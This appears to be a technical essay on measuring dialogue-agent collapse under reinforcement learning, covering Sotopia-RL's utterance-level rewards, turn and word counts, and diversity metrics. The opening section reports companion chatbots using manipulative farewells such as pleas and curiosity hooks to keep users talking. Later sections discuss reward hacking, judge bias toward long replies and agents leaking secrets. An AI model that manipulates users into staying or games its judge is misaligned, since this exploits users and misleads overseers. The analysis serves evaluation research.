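| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to be left | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 | 70 |

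All five manipulative responses kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which drew about 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell. Those messages averaged fewer than five words each, so the effect looks much bigger when measured in turns than in words.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message. In about 75% of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were being polite. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made people more curious than a neutral farewell did, but it had no measurable effect on how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

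The survey suggests that some of these tactics drive users away. The plea and the arm-grabbing made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. However, the hint kept people talking longest and made them no more inclined to quit than the neutral farewell did. A developer who watched only turn counts and complaints would see no reason to remove the hint. People may react differently to a companion they have known for months than to an invented app they read about, so the long-term loss of users could be larger or smaller.

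The audit doesn't show that the apps learned these responses from a reward for longer conversations. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the responses came from optimisation, the developers' instructions or fine-tuning, and the paper includes no replies from the companies. Chai, which had published its method for prolonging conversations two years earlier, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that manipulated users. That is some evidence against a simple link between rewarding longer conversations and manipulation, though Chai may have changed its method before the audit.

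Still, if each further message earned the agent one point, the hint in the experiment would earn 3.60 points on average and the neutral farewell 0.23. A developer could remove this incentive by counting turns only up to the user's first goodbye. That would help in only a minority of conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations they checked on three chatbots, though in more than half of the longest ones.

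The hint is also a templated reply, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. An agent rewarded for turns could learn to give it to every user who tries to leave, which would raise its turns per dialogue.

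## The Sotopia-RL experiment

Yu and colleagues trained dialogue agents by reinforcement learning without rewarding extra turns, yet the agents kept talking almost until the turn cap. A judge gives one score to a whole dialogue, so a clever offer and an idle greeting in the same dialogue get the same score. Their method, Sotopia-RL, was designed to fix this by turning the score into a separate reward for each utterance. The way it does so may explain why the agents talked for so long.

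### Dividing the score among utterances

GPT-4o played both characters in the training dialogues and rated each dialogue once it was finished. A language model, again GPT-4o, then read the whole dialogue and judged how important each of an agent's utterances was to the result. With that importance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward for an utterance is

r = G × A

where G is the dialogue's score and A is the utterance's importance.

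The instructions tell the model to give 0 to an utterance with no impact, 1 or 2 to one with moderate impact and 3 to one with significant impact. The model should ignore how well the utterance is written but take the partner's response into account. Once the agent has reached its goal, no later utterance may get more than 1 for the goal.

Suppose Maya arranges the swap with Daniel and the judge gives her 9 for goal completion. Her rewards might look like this.

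| Maya's utterance | Importance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi Daniel, how are you?" | 0 | 0 |
| "Could you take my Saturday shift?" | 1 | 3 |
| "When does the recital end?" | 2 | 6 |
| "If you come in at four, I'll work your Friday evening." | 3 | 9 |
| "Thanks so much, see you Monday!" | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o gives Maya's question about the recital a 6 because the later turns show that the answer led to the swap. A judge that scored the question as soon as she asked it might have found no progress.

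Yu and colleagues calculated the relationship and knowledge rewards in the same way as the goal reward, then averaged the three. For comparison, they also trained an agent on the goal reward alone.

The way credit was divided among utterances made a large difference. Sotopia-RL compared four methods, with the goal as the only reward, and tested each agent on the 14 hardest SOTOPIA scenarios with a behaviour-cloned agent as its partner. The formula above led to a goal score of 7.21. Dividing the score into shares that add up to G led to 6.74, giving all the credit to the single most important utterance led to 6.64, and giving every utterance the same reward led to 5.61. The agent they all started from, trained by behaviour cloning alone, scored 6.76, so only the formula above improved on it.

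### Predicting the reward without seeing the ending

During reinforcement learning, the agent writes new replies, and nobody knows how those conversations would have ended. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict an utterance's reward from the utterance and the dialogue before it. If questions like Maya's received a reward of 6 in two dialogues out of three and 0 in the third, the reward model should learn to predict about 4. Its predictions are closer to a forecast of how useful such a question usually is, even though its training labels were assigned with knowledge of how each dialogue ended.

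Training improved on behaviour cloning only when the labels were made with hindsight. When GPT-4o labelled each utterance using only the preceding dialogue, the trained agent's goal score was 6.69, slightly below behaviour cloning. When GPT-4o used the whole dialogue and the agent was trained on all three rewards, the score was 7.81. The choice of labelling model seems to matter less, because weaker models' labels correlated above 0.7 with each other and with GPT-4o's.

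Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAVOIR* that such labels reward an utterance for what happened to follow it rather than for what it made possible. If Maya makes a good offer and Daniel is in a bad mood, the offer gets little credit. *SAVOIR* also points out that nothing guarantees that a language model divides the credit fairly.

Their alternative removes some of an agent's utterances, along with the partner's responses to them, and has two models continue the conversation from what is left. Suppose the continued dialogues score 5 on average with neither Maya's question nor her offer, 6 with the question alone, 7 with the offer alone and 9 with both. The question adds 1 point without the offer and 2 points with it, so its credit is the average, 1.5. The offer adds 2 or 3 points, so its credit is 2.5. The two credits add up to 4, the full improvement from 5 to 9. Game theorists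 call this average the Shapley value. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, because Feng and colleagues sample up to 200 combinations of utterances per dialogue and continue the conversation twice from each.

Feng and colleagues report a goal score of 7.18 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as the partner, compared with 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. But Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL, their own agent, in that setting, which would make the two methods almost equal. For the full set of tasks, Feng and colleagues list the same score for Sotopia-RL that Yu and colleagues gave for behaviour cloning, so their comparison may contain a copying error. It is therefore unclear whether the more resource-intensive method of assigning credit produces a better agent.

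### Training on one reply at a time

The agent and the reward model both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The agent first learned to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues. It then trained with GRPO, in which it wrote 16 replies to the same partial dialogue and the reward model scored each one. The conversation did not continue after any of these replies. The agent wrote no hidden reasoning, so all the text it produced was for its partner.

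Yu and colleagues argue that improving single replies is enough to improve whole dialogues, provided the rewards for those replies are good. Their results support this. With GPT-4o as its partner, the Sotopia-RL agent scored 7.17 on the hard tasks, while GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. They note that an agent that had only learned to copy GPT-4o should not have beaten it.

### What the two counts showed

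To check for collapse, Yu and colleagues counted words and turns for four agents. The last column below is a rough estimate of the number of words one speaker says in a dialogue, calculated as words per utterance times half the number of turns.

| Agent | Words per utterance | Turns per dialogue | Words per speaker (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37.17 | 14.44 | 270 |
| SOTOPIA-π | 35.50 | 10.81 | 190 |
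| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 51.83 | 19.41 | 500 |
| Sotopia-RL | 76.53 | 19.59 | 750 |

Reinforcement learning lengthened both the replies and the dialogues. The agent trained on the goal reward alone wrote replies 39% longer than the behaviour-cloned agent's, and its dialogues lasted five more turns, although that reward might have been expected to encourage quick agreements. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards made the replies longer still, about twice the length of the cloned agent's.

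SOTOPIA-π, which trains an agent to imitate its own highest-scoring dialogues, produced the shortest dialogues. They had a quarter fewer turns than those of the behaviour-cloned agent, though the replies were nearly as long. SOTOPIA-π's goal score was slightly higher than behaviour cloning's on the hard tasks (6.84 against 6.76) but lower on the full set (7.36 against 7.80), where its knowledge and relationship scores were also lower. The agent may have ended its dialogues too early, or it may have become worse at negotiating for some other reason.

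Yu and colleagues conclude that their trained model "does not exhibit shortcut degeneration and remains safe and diverse". The average turn counts are enough to support the conclusion about early ending, even without a figure for how much individual dialogues varied. Dialogues were capped at 20 turns, so any that ended early fell at least one turn short. The Sotopia-RL agent's dialogues averaged only 0.41 turns short of the cap, so at least 59% reached it and at most 2.6% ended by turn 4. For the goal-only agent, at least 41% reached the cap and at most 3.7% ended by turn 4.

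No such calculation is possible for SOTOPIA-π. Its dialogues might all have lasted about eleven turns, or half might have stopped after four turns while the other half ran to nearly eighteen. In the second case, the agent would often have quit almost immediately.

The cap may also hide a difference between the two reinforcement-learning agents. Without it, one might have finished by turn 22, while the other might never have stopped.

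The claim about diversity has much less support, because the counts don't compare the text of one reply with another. An agent that gave every partner the same 77-word reply would average as many words per utterance as one that wrote a new 77-word reply each time.

The sample dialogues don't suggest anything so extreme. In one, the Sotopia-RL agent plays Micah, a pharmacist in a support group, who advises Giselle, an art student, about social anxiety. He suggests an art class or a photography club, which suits an art student. He also says that it's okay to feel nervous and that progress takes time, which he could say to anyone in the group. Yu and colleagues chose which handful of dialogues to print, so these samples can't show how often the agent gives stock advice.

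### Why the agents may have kept talking

The reward may explain the long dialogues, though this is an inference that Yu and colleagues did not test. In the example above, Maya's goodbye gets no reward because the swap is already settled and her thanks don't affect it. A reward model trained on many such labels will predict a low reward for goodbyes in general.

Suppose the agent generates several candidate replies once Daniel has agreed. One is "Thanks so much, see you Monday!" and another is "I'll bring you a coffee on Friday, and you have to tell me how the recital went." The second might get a small reward for helping the relationship. GRPO scores replies relative to each other, so even a small advantage is enough to make training favour it. The agent faces the same choice at the next turn.

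Nothing in this setup encourages the agent to finish a dialogue sooner. The training has no turn penalty and no discount, and because each training example is a single reply, the agent is never rewarded more for a finished dialogue than for an unfinished one. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, trained on whole dialogues and reduced the value of a final score that arrived late.

The coffee example doesn't apply to the goal-only agent, which gets no reward for the relationship. But this agent averaged 7.21 out of 10 on the hard tasks, so in many dialogues it hadn't fully reached its goal. In those dialogues, another attempt at persuasion might earn more reward than a goodbye, which earns none.

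The agent that received the same reward for every utterance could help to test this explanation. In a dialogue that went well, its goodbye received the same reward as its best offer, so it should have been more likely to end the conversation. But the comparison of turns and words doesn't include that agent. A more direct test would be to give a high reward to a goodbye that follows a completed deal, retrain the agent, and count the turns again.

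The longer replies may have a separate cause. The reward averages scores for goal, relationship and knowledge, so a reply that serves all three scores higher than a reply that serves one. Yu and colleagues give an example from a scenario by Zhou and colleagues in which two friends are camping on a cold night with one blanket. The agent plays Naomi, who wants Sophia to share it. In a single utterance, Naomi sympathises with Sophia's wish to be comfortable, promises to stay close to the fire, and proposes sharing. Each takes about a sentence, and the agent trained on all three rewards used about 25 more words per utterance than the goal-only agent.

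Yu and colleagues also had the behaviour-cloned agent write several candidate replies at each turn and used the reward model to pick the best. With the combined reward, this raised the goal score on the hard tasks only from 6.76 to 6.85, while reinforcement learning with the same reward raised it to 7.81. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from replies that the cloned agent rarely or never wrote. These replies may have been longer or better argued.

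### Whether the agent improved or learned to please the judge

In reward hacking, an agent learns to earn higher scores by exploiting its reward, without getting better at its task. Yu and colleagues looked for this by changing the agent's partner, then changing the judge, and finally asking people. They also checked that the trained agent was no more likely than the cloned one to produce toxic text.

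The table shows goal scores on the hard tasks with five different partners, always with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Partner | Behaviour cloning | Goal only | Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned agent | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The Sotopia-RL agent scores highest with all five partners, so it didn't just learn to manipulate one of them. Its gain over behaviour cloning ranges from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude. The smallest gain may be chance, because the agent's score with GPT-4o differs by 0.22 between this test (7.39) and the main results (7.17), in what appears to be the same setting. With Claude, the average over all seven dimensions is lower for Sotopia-RL (3.24) than for behaviour cloning (3.35). The goal-only agent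 does worse than the cloned agent with two of the five partners.

The results are more consistent across judges, with GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B all ranking the three agents in the same order. Each gave Sotopia-RL a goal score 0.86 to 1.49 points higher than behaviour cloning's. This makes it unlikely that the agent was exploiting a quirk of GPT-4o, which supplied its training labels.

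However, all five judges are language models and could all score long replies higher, in which case changing the judge wouldn't reveal the bias. The AMPO agents provide some evidence that length alone doesn't raise goal scores in SOTOPIA. Without a length penalty, they became much wordier and their goal scores mostly fell. A bias toward length could still account for part of the gain.

#### What people thought

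Human ratings are the best check on this, and Yu and colleagues collected them for 28 hard-task dialogues per agent. Two annotators from a team of four rated each dialogue without knowing which method had produced the agent.

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

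People rated the goal-only agent 0.39 points higher than SOTOPIA-π, and GPT-4o rated it 0.37 points higher. GPT-4o rated Sotopia-RL another 0.60 points higher than the goal-only agent, but people rated it only 0.09 points higher. Replies also grew from 52 words with the goal-only agent to 77 with Sotopia-RL. If GPT-4o gives extra credit for long replies that cover several aims at once, this would widen the gap between its scores and people's.

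The sample is too small to settle the question. If individual dialogue scores typically vary by 2 points around their average, the difference between two agents with 28 dialogues each has a standard error of about 0.5. A true improvement of 0.60 could easily be measured as 0.09. GPT-4o's figures are also identical to its averages over the whole hard test, which has 140 dialogues, so the two columns probably cover different sets of dialogues.

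GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 for SOTOPIA-π, 0.75 for the goal-only agent and 0.87 for Sotopia-RL. GPT-4o was therefore best at telling good dialogues from bad ones for the agent it seems to have overrated the most. Both can be true if it overrated all of that agent's dialogues by roughly the same amount, since adding a constant to the ratings doesn't change the correlation.

The annotators rated only how far the agent had achieved its goal, not whether the conversation dragged on. The written guidelines cover dragging on under believability, with the example of a dialogue that "kept sounding like it was winding down but kept going", but that speaker still gets 8 out of 10 in the sample answer. GPT-4o's believability scores hardly changed with length either. On the hard tasks, it gave both the behaviour-cloned agent and the Sotopia-RL agent 9.01, although the Sotopia-RL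 agent used twice as many words per utterance and usually talked until the environment stopped it.

#### Secrets

The extra talk may have made the agent more likely to reveal secrets. On the full set of tasks, the score for keeping secrets, which runs from −10 to 0, was −0.09 for behaviour cloning and −0.61 for Sotopia-RL. If a typical leak lowers the score by 5 points, the behaviour-cloned agent revealed a secret in about 2% of dialogues and the Sotopia-RL agent in about 12%.

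The number of turns doesn't explain the leaks, because the goal-only agent took almost as many and scored −0.06. Agents trained only on relationship or only on knowledge scored −0.03. The leaks appeared when Yu and colleagues combined the three rewards, and got worse when one of the three counted double, with scores between −0.74 and −1.31. Perhaps a longer reply has more room for private information. An agent might also have learned that sharing something private wins the partner's trust and gets something private in return, which would raise both the relationship and knowledge rewards.

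Adding believability as a fourth reward brought the score for secrets back to −0.08, but the goal score on the hard tasks fell to 6.30, below that of behaviour cloning. The scores for secrets are uncertain because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings on this dimension agreed poorly with people's.

The leaks are easy to miss in the overall results because they lower the average over seven dimensions by less than 0.1, and that average still rose from 3.55 for behaviour cloning to 3.94 for Sotopia-RL.

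## Where turn and word counts mislead

An agent that talks until the turn cap may have run out of useful things to say long before. For this reason, *SOTOPIA-Ω* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts fewer turns as an improvement. By that standard, the rise from 14 turns to nearly 20 in the Sotopia-RL experiment would look like a fault.

### Long dialogues that go nowhere

Zhang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 play both characters in SOTOPIA and rated how close each one was to its goal after every turn. The scores hardly rose after the first few turns. After about six turns, the two speakers typically began to defend the same positions over and over, which the researchers call a prolonged deadlock. GPT-4's dialogues averaged 15.2 turns, so more than half of a typical dialogue may have added little.

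In one example, Hendrick wants his friend Ethan to give a charity $500 instead of the $200 Ethan had planned. Ethan offers $300 in his first reply and says that is his limit. Hendrick asks for $500 again, Ethan repeats his limit, and by the sixth turn they are thanking each other for understanding. The program then makes both speakers follow a negotiation procedure, in which they list what they care about, compare their lists and make proposals. Eight turns later, Ethan has agreed to help plan future events and use his software skills to attract donors.

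The donor still gave only $300. The later turns were useful if Hendrick cares about the charity's work in general, but not if he only wants a bigger donation. The number of turns is the same either way.

The second problem is "parroting", where an agent's contributions are nearly identical. Maya would be parroting if she asked Daniel ten times, in slightly different words, to take her Saturday shift. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this in both Llama3-8B and GPT-4. Goal scores didn't fall as contributions became more alike, and sometimes rose. Some agents repeated themselves and still got a perfect goal score, so a developer who checked only turn counts and goal scores could miss the problem.

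The researchers tried to train smaller agents out of these habits by having them imitate dialogues written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which could switch to the negotiation procedure when progress stalled. This is behaviour cloning, not reinforcement learning.

The table shows results for agents talking to copies of themselves. The diversity score runs from 0 to 100 and is low when an agent's contributions within one dialogue are nearly identical.

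| Agent | Turns per dialogue | Diversity score | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| Mistral-7B, *SOTOPIA-π* training | 16.7 | 77.41 | 8.25 |
| Mistral-7B, strategy training | 15.8 | 79.70 | 8.73 |
| Llama3-8B | 19.9 | 69.08 | 8.12 |
| Llama3-8B, strategy training | 17.6 | 79.01 | 8.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0 | 80.37 | 8.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, strategy training | 17.0 | 81.87 | 8.91 |
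| GPT-4 | 15.2 | 91.47 | 8.60 |

Before strategy training, Mistral-7B's dialogues ran for almost the full 20 turns, but its contributions were largely repetitive. After training, its dialogues were about four turns shorter and its contributions became far more varied. Someone watching only for a drop in turns could have mistaken this improvement for the start of a collapse.

Dialogues with fewer turns aren't reliably more varied. The three small models all averaged between 19.7 and 20 turns before strategy training, but their diversity scores were 17, 69 and 80. Strategy training shortened Qwen2.5-7B's dialogues by three turns but raised its diversity score by only 1.5. The score compares contributions only within a dialogue, so it can't show whether an agent tells every partner the same thing.

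Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the shorter dialogues as a side effect of better behaviour, since the agents strayed from the subject and restated their views less often. Another of their experiments supports this. When the larger model wrote dialogues for the same 2,281 tasks, it produced 45,700 training examples without special strategies and 25,900 with them. If each turn became one example, the dialogues averaged about 20 turns and 11 turns respectively. A Mistral agent trained on the longer dialogues scored 6.19 for goal completion on the hard tasks, compared with 7.28 for the strategy-trained one.

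But part of the reduction was built into the training data. While writing the example conversations, the larger model regularly checked whether each one should end, for example because the speakers had spent more than four turns on the same unproductive topic or had already said goodbye. It ran the check five times, and if any of the five results favoured ending, the next speaker had to leave. If each check independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm 41% of the time. The smaller agents may therefore have learned to leave sooner because the speakers in their examples did, and some of those exits may have come too early.

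### Short replies and prompt exits

Words per utterance can be equally misleading. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people used far fewer words per turn than GPT-4 and still came closer to their goals. When people were paired with each other, their average goal score was 6.15, also significantly above GPT-4's.

The difference between how GPT-4 and people bargained had little to do with length. When GPT-4 was a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any concession took it over its target. People opened at $400, which takes no more words to say, and often settled below $454.

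The goal scores probably exaggerate people's advantage, because Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. People also lost an average of 0.6 points for breaking social rules when they faced GPT-4, which lost none. The results still show that short replies can work well.

Maya could make her offer to Daniel in 14 words: "It's over by three? Come in at four, then, and I'll do your Friday." She could also use 39: "I completely understand how much the recital means to you and your daughter, and I'd never want you to miss it. Since it's over by three, would you consider coming in at four if I worked your Friday evening?" The longer version is warmer, which might matter to Daniel, but the offer is the same. An agent that learned to prefer the shorter version would use 64% fewer words without becoming more generic.

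Ending a conversation promptly can also be a good sign. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) had pairs of characters meet about 40 times in a row and remember their earlier meetings. The models playing them often kept chatting about unrelated topics after both characters had reached their goals. GPT-4, the judge, overlooked this and other faults and rated the conversations as more believable than they were.

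Goel and Zhu therefore gave the judge a checklist of eight requirements, including that an agent should leave promptly once it has reached its goal. Each failure takes 5 points off the agent's believability score, which can't exceed 10, so two failures reduce it to zero.

Two of the other requirements also cover faults that can lengthen a dialogue. An agent fails if it does nothing for several turns or keeps repeating itself. Rewording the same sentiment counts as repetition, as when an agent says it "cannot wait to do this" and, in its next turn, that it is "looking forward to doing this with you".

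A human annotator checked 100 dialogues for each item on the list and agreed with GPT-4 least often about whether the agent left promptly, in 78 dialogues. In 14 of the 50 dialogues where GPT-4 judged that the agent had left promptly, the annotator thought it had stayed too long. GPT-4's contradictory instructions may be partly responsible. A score of 1 normally means that the agent passed, but for this item the instructions also assign a 1 to an agent that keeps talking for several turns after reaching its goal.

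When the models had the full text of their earlier conversations as memory, they failed more of the checklist as the meetings went on. Goel and Zhu didn't train them between meetings, so the decline came from the growing amount of text they had to read. An agent that prolongs a conversation or repeats itself may not have learned to do so from a reward.

### What an average can hide

A turn cap can hide a real change in the length of an agent's dialogues. Suppose that without a cap, half of the dialogues would take 16 turns and the other half 30, and that after training the longer ones would take only 22. The uncapped average falls from 23 turns to 19, but with a cap of 20 turns, the measured average is 18 both before and after training.

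Before strategy training, Qwen2.5-7B's dialogues averaged 20.0 turns after rounding, with a cap of 20. By the same calculation as for the Sotopia-RL agents, at least 95% of them must have reached the cap.

An average can also stay the same when some dialogues get shorter and others get longer. Suppose every dialogue lasted 12 turns before training. After training, the agent leaves at turn 3 if its partner refuses its first request, and exchanges pleasantries until turn 18 if its partner agrees. If 40% of partners refuse, the average is still 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 18 = 12 turns, even though the agent now gives up too soon on some partners and talks too long with the others.

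Average words per utterance can also mislead, because an agent that leaves a dialogue early adds few utterances to the average. Suppose it gives half of its partners a single eight-word reply before leaving, and gives each of the others ten 50-word replies. The average over all replies is (8 + 500)/11, or about 46 words, which looks normal. Averaging within each dialogue first, and then across dialogues, gives 29 words, because the abandoned partners then count as much as the others.

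#### Turns without speech

If the developer also counts turns in which the agent gestures, does nothing or leaves, the average number of words per turn can fall without any spoken reply getting shorter.

An agent that speaks 40 words in each of nine turns and then leaves on its tenth without speaking averages 36 words per turn. If it leaves on its fourth turn instead, it averages 30. The shorter dialogue also lowers the word average here, so turn and word counts are not independent evidence of collapse. Gestures have a larger effect. If the agent spends half of its turns on the three-word gesture "smiles and nods" and speaks 40 words in each of the others, it averages 21.5.

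Averaging over spoken turns alone avoids this problem, but the developer should also report how many turns contained no speech. Otherwise, an agent that spoke once and did nothing for nine turns would have a normal word average and turn count.

Speaker labels in the transcript can also distort the word count. Zhang, Liu and colleagues deleted labels such as "Mia Sanders said:" before comparing an agent's contributions, because the shared name would have made them look more alike. The same label adds three words to the count for every utterance. This barely changes the count for a 77-word reply, but it makes an eight-word reply look more than a third longer.

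#### The partner's influence

Either speaker can end a SOTOPIA dialogue, so the turn count depends partly on the partner. A weak partner can lengthen a dialogue through no fault of the agent. In one dialogue that Zhou and colleagues describe, two characters were trying to find out whether they had a mutual friend. Llama-2 kept ignoring the question, so GPT-4 had to ask again.

The partner matters even more when an agent talks to a copy of itself, because training changes both sides. Suppose each speaker has a 5% chance of leaving at each of its own turns. With a cap of 20, dialogues last 12.8 turns on average. Training then raises the agent's chance of leaving to 15%. If it talks to a copy of itself, the average falls to 6.4 turns. If it speaks first with a partner whose chance of leaving is still 5% per turn, the average falls only to 8.5. The drop is about 50% larger when the agent talks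 to its copy, even though the agent has changed by the same amount in both tests.

Testing different agents with the same partner makes the comparison fairer, but the partner still reacts to what each agent does. Suppose two agents never end a dialogue themselves. One nags, so the partner leaves at turn 8, while the other is pleasant and the partner stays until the 20-turn limit. From the turn counts alone, the first agent would seem to quit early, even though the partner ended the dialogue. With a patient partner, an agent that gives stock replies might even have longer dialogues than a good one, because the partner has to keep repeating its questions.

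Turn counts are hard to compare between studies. The *SOTOPIA-π* agent averaged 16.7 turns in *SOTOPIA-Ω*, but an agent trained by the same method averaged 10.8 in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. The two studies may have used different underlying models, tasks or conversation partners, any of which could explain the gap.

### When every dialogue has the same length

A turn count can't reveal anything about an agent if the developer fixes the number of turns in advance. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Das, Kottur and colleagues trained two neural networks to play a guessing game about a photograph over a fixed number of rounds. One network saw the photograph and answered questions. The other saw only a one-sentence caption, asked the questions, and after each answer estimated a list of numbers describing the photograph.

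After each round, both networks received a reward equal to how much closer the questioner's estimate had moved to the correct numbers. If the distance went from 10 to 8, then to 7, and then stayed at 7, the rewards were 2, 1 and 0. Over the whole game, the rewards add up to the first distance minus the last. A repeated question that doesn't change the estimate gets a reward of 0 and no penalty, but it takes the place of a question that might have helped.

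Das and colleagues noticed that the networks sometimes repeated themselves. Two years later, Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured this repetition in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (2019). They ran games of ten rounds (20 turns) and counted how many of the ten questions in each game were distinct.

| Questioner | Turns per dialogue | Different questions, out of ten |
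|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 20 | 6.57 |
| Reinforcement learning, as in 2017 | 20 | 6.70 |
| Supervised training with a repetition penalty | 20 | 7.45 |
| Reinforcement learning with a repetition penalty | 20 | 8.19 |

About a third of the questions in the 2017 version were repeats, which the turn count doesn't show. The questioner repeated itself just as much after supervised training alone, so reinforcement learning evidently didn't cause the problem.

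Murahari and colleagues explain the repetition as a loop. The questioner bases each question on an internal summary of the game so far. When it repeats a question, it gets an answer it already has, so the summary hardly changes and the next question is likely to be similar too. Without new information, the questioner's guesses soon stop improving. Eventually they get worse, because it starts to forget useful answers from earlier in the game.

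The researchers first tried to stop the repetition by penalizing the questioner when its summaries in consecutive rounds pointed in a similar direction. The network learned to reverse the summary's direction each round, and then repeated its questions in alternate rounds. Their final penalty used the size of the summaries instead. With it, about 15% of questions still matched the question from two rounds earlier, compared with 22% after ordinary supervised training. Readers found the dialogues from reinforcement learning with this penalty more consistent, fluent and detailed than those from the 2017 version.

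Turn counts can be ambiguous even when games vary in length. In a game from *Multimodal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy for Task-Oriented Visual Dialog* (2018), the agent had to pick the right image out of 20. The game ended when the agent guessed correctly, made three wrong guesses, or reached the maximum number of turns. A short game could therefore mean a quick success or three hasty mistakes. To tell them apart, the developer has to separate the turn counts by how each game ended.

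Tracking an agent's progress during the dialogue works whether or not the length is fixed. *Enhancing Visual Dialog Questioner with Entity-based Strategy Learning and Augmented Guesser* (2021) used ten-round dialogues and tracked guessing performance as the dialogue progressed. If a questioner wasted its later rounds, this measure would show that its guesses had stopped improving. The turn-by-turn goal scores in *SOTOPIA-Ω* reveal deadlock in the same way.

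### What the counts can still do

Turn and word counts are easy to compute, and they don't depend on a judge that might be biased toward long replies. A sharp drop from a matched baseline is a useful warning. To get a matched baseline, the developer tests the agent as it was before reinforcement learning, with the same scenarios, partner and turn cap, and counts words the same way.

A developer needs more dialogues to detect a smaller drop in average turn count. If the number of turns per dialogue has a standard deviation of 5, the difference in averages between two agents with 100 dialogues each has a standard error of about 0.7 turns. Chance would then be very unlikely to produce a drop of three turns but could easily produce a drop of one.

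Even a large drop in turn or word counts doesn't mean the agent has collapsed. Mistral-7B's dialogues got four turns shorter after strategy training, and its scores improved on all seven SOTOPIA dimensions. To find out what changed, the developer has to read transcripts. The shortest dialogues are the place to start, compared with dialogues from the same scenarios before training. These may not be representative, so it also helps to read some dialogues at random. If a fault occurs in 10% of dialogues, 30 random transcripts have a 96% chance of including an example.

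Several other figures make the two counts easier to interpret, and most of them come from the same transcripts.

| What to report | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Share of dialogues that reached the cap | Differences in length that the cap hides |
| Share of dialogues still running after each turn | A mixture of very short and very long dialogues |
| Who ended each dialogue, and whether the agent had reached its goal | Quitting, as opposed to finishing or driving the partner away |
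| Words per spoken turn, and the number of turns without speech | Changes caused by gestures, silence or exits |
| Word averages over all replies and by dialogue | Short replies in dialogues that ended early |
| Goal score after each turn | Deadlock and talk that continues after the goal |

These figures may still not show whether an agent left too early. To test this, the developer can delete the agent's exit and continue the conversation for several more turns. If the average goal score rises from 6.0 to 7.5 over 50 such dialogues, the agent was leaving too soon. If it stays at 6.0, either the exits were reasonable or the agent could not find a better deal. To help distinguish these explanations, the developer can have a stronger model take over after the deleted exit, since it might find a deal the agent missed.

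## Measures that detect templated replies directly

Detecting templated replies requires comparing replies with one another or with the conversations they answer, which turn and word counts don't do. The simplest alternatives count repeated words, and more demanding ones test whether a reply depends on what the partner said.

### Counting repeated words

Li and colleagues counted distinct words and word pairs to show that their subtitle models had become less dull. The usual form of this measure is called distinct-n:

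distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

If an agent says "That sounds good to me" to ten partners, it produces 50 words but only 5 different ones, so its distinct-1 is 0.10, compared with 1.0 if it had said the phrase once.

Distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows, because every speaker eventually reuses words. Imagine someone who picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. The expected number of different words in N words of speech is

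1,000 × (1 − 0.999ᴺ)

This gives 237 different words in a 270-word speech (a distinct-1 of 0.88) and 528 in a 750-word speech (a distinct-1 of 0.70). The behaviour-cloned agent said roughly 270 words per dialogue and the Sotopia-RL agent roughly 750, so the Sotopia-RL agent would probably look less varied on this measure even if it were equally varied.

One correction divides the number of different words by the number expected if words were chosen at random. The random speaker then scores about 1 at either length, while ten copies of "That sounds good to me" still score about 0.10 (5 divided by 48.8). Because people use words like "the" and "you" far more often than others, the corrected score can still fall in long texts.

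Another correction, the moving-average type-token ratio, calculates the share of different words inside a sliding window of fixed length and averages the results. The window has to be longer than the template to detect the repetition. The ten copies get a perfect score with a window of five words, because any five consecutive words are all different, but they score 0.5 with a window of ten.

Even a perfect correction for length would leave the bigger problem that distinct-1 can be high when replies are templated. An agent that used "I understand", "That makes sense" and "Fair enough" once each would have a distinct-1 of 1.0, because the three replies have no words in common.

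### Overlap, compression and grammar

BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, measures how many of a text's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses an agent's own replies as the references:

self-BLEU = average of BLEU(d, d′) over all pairs of replies d and d′

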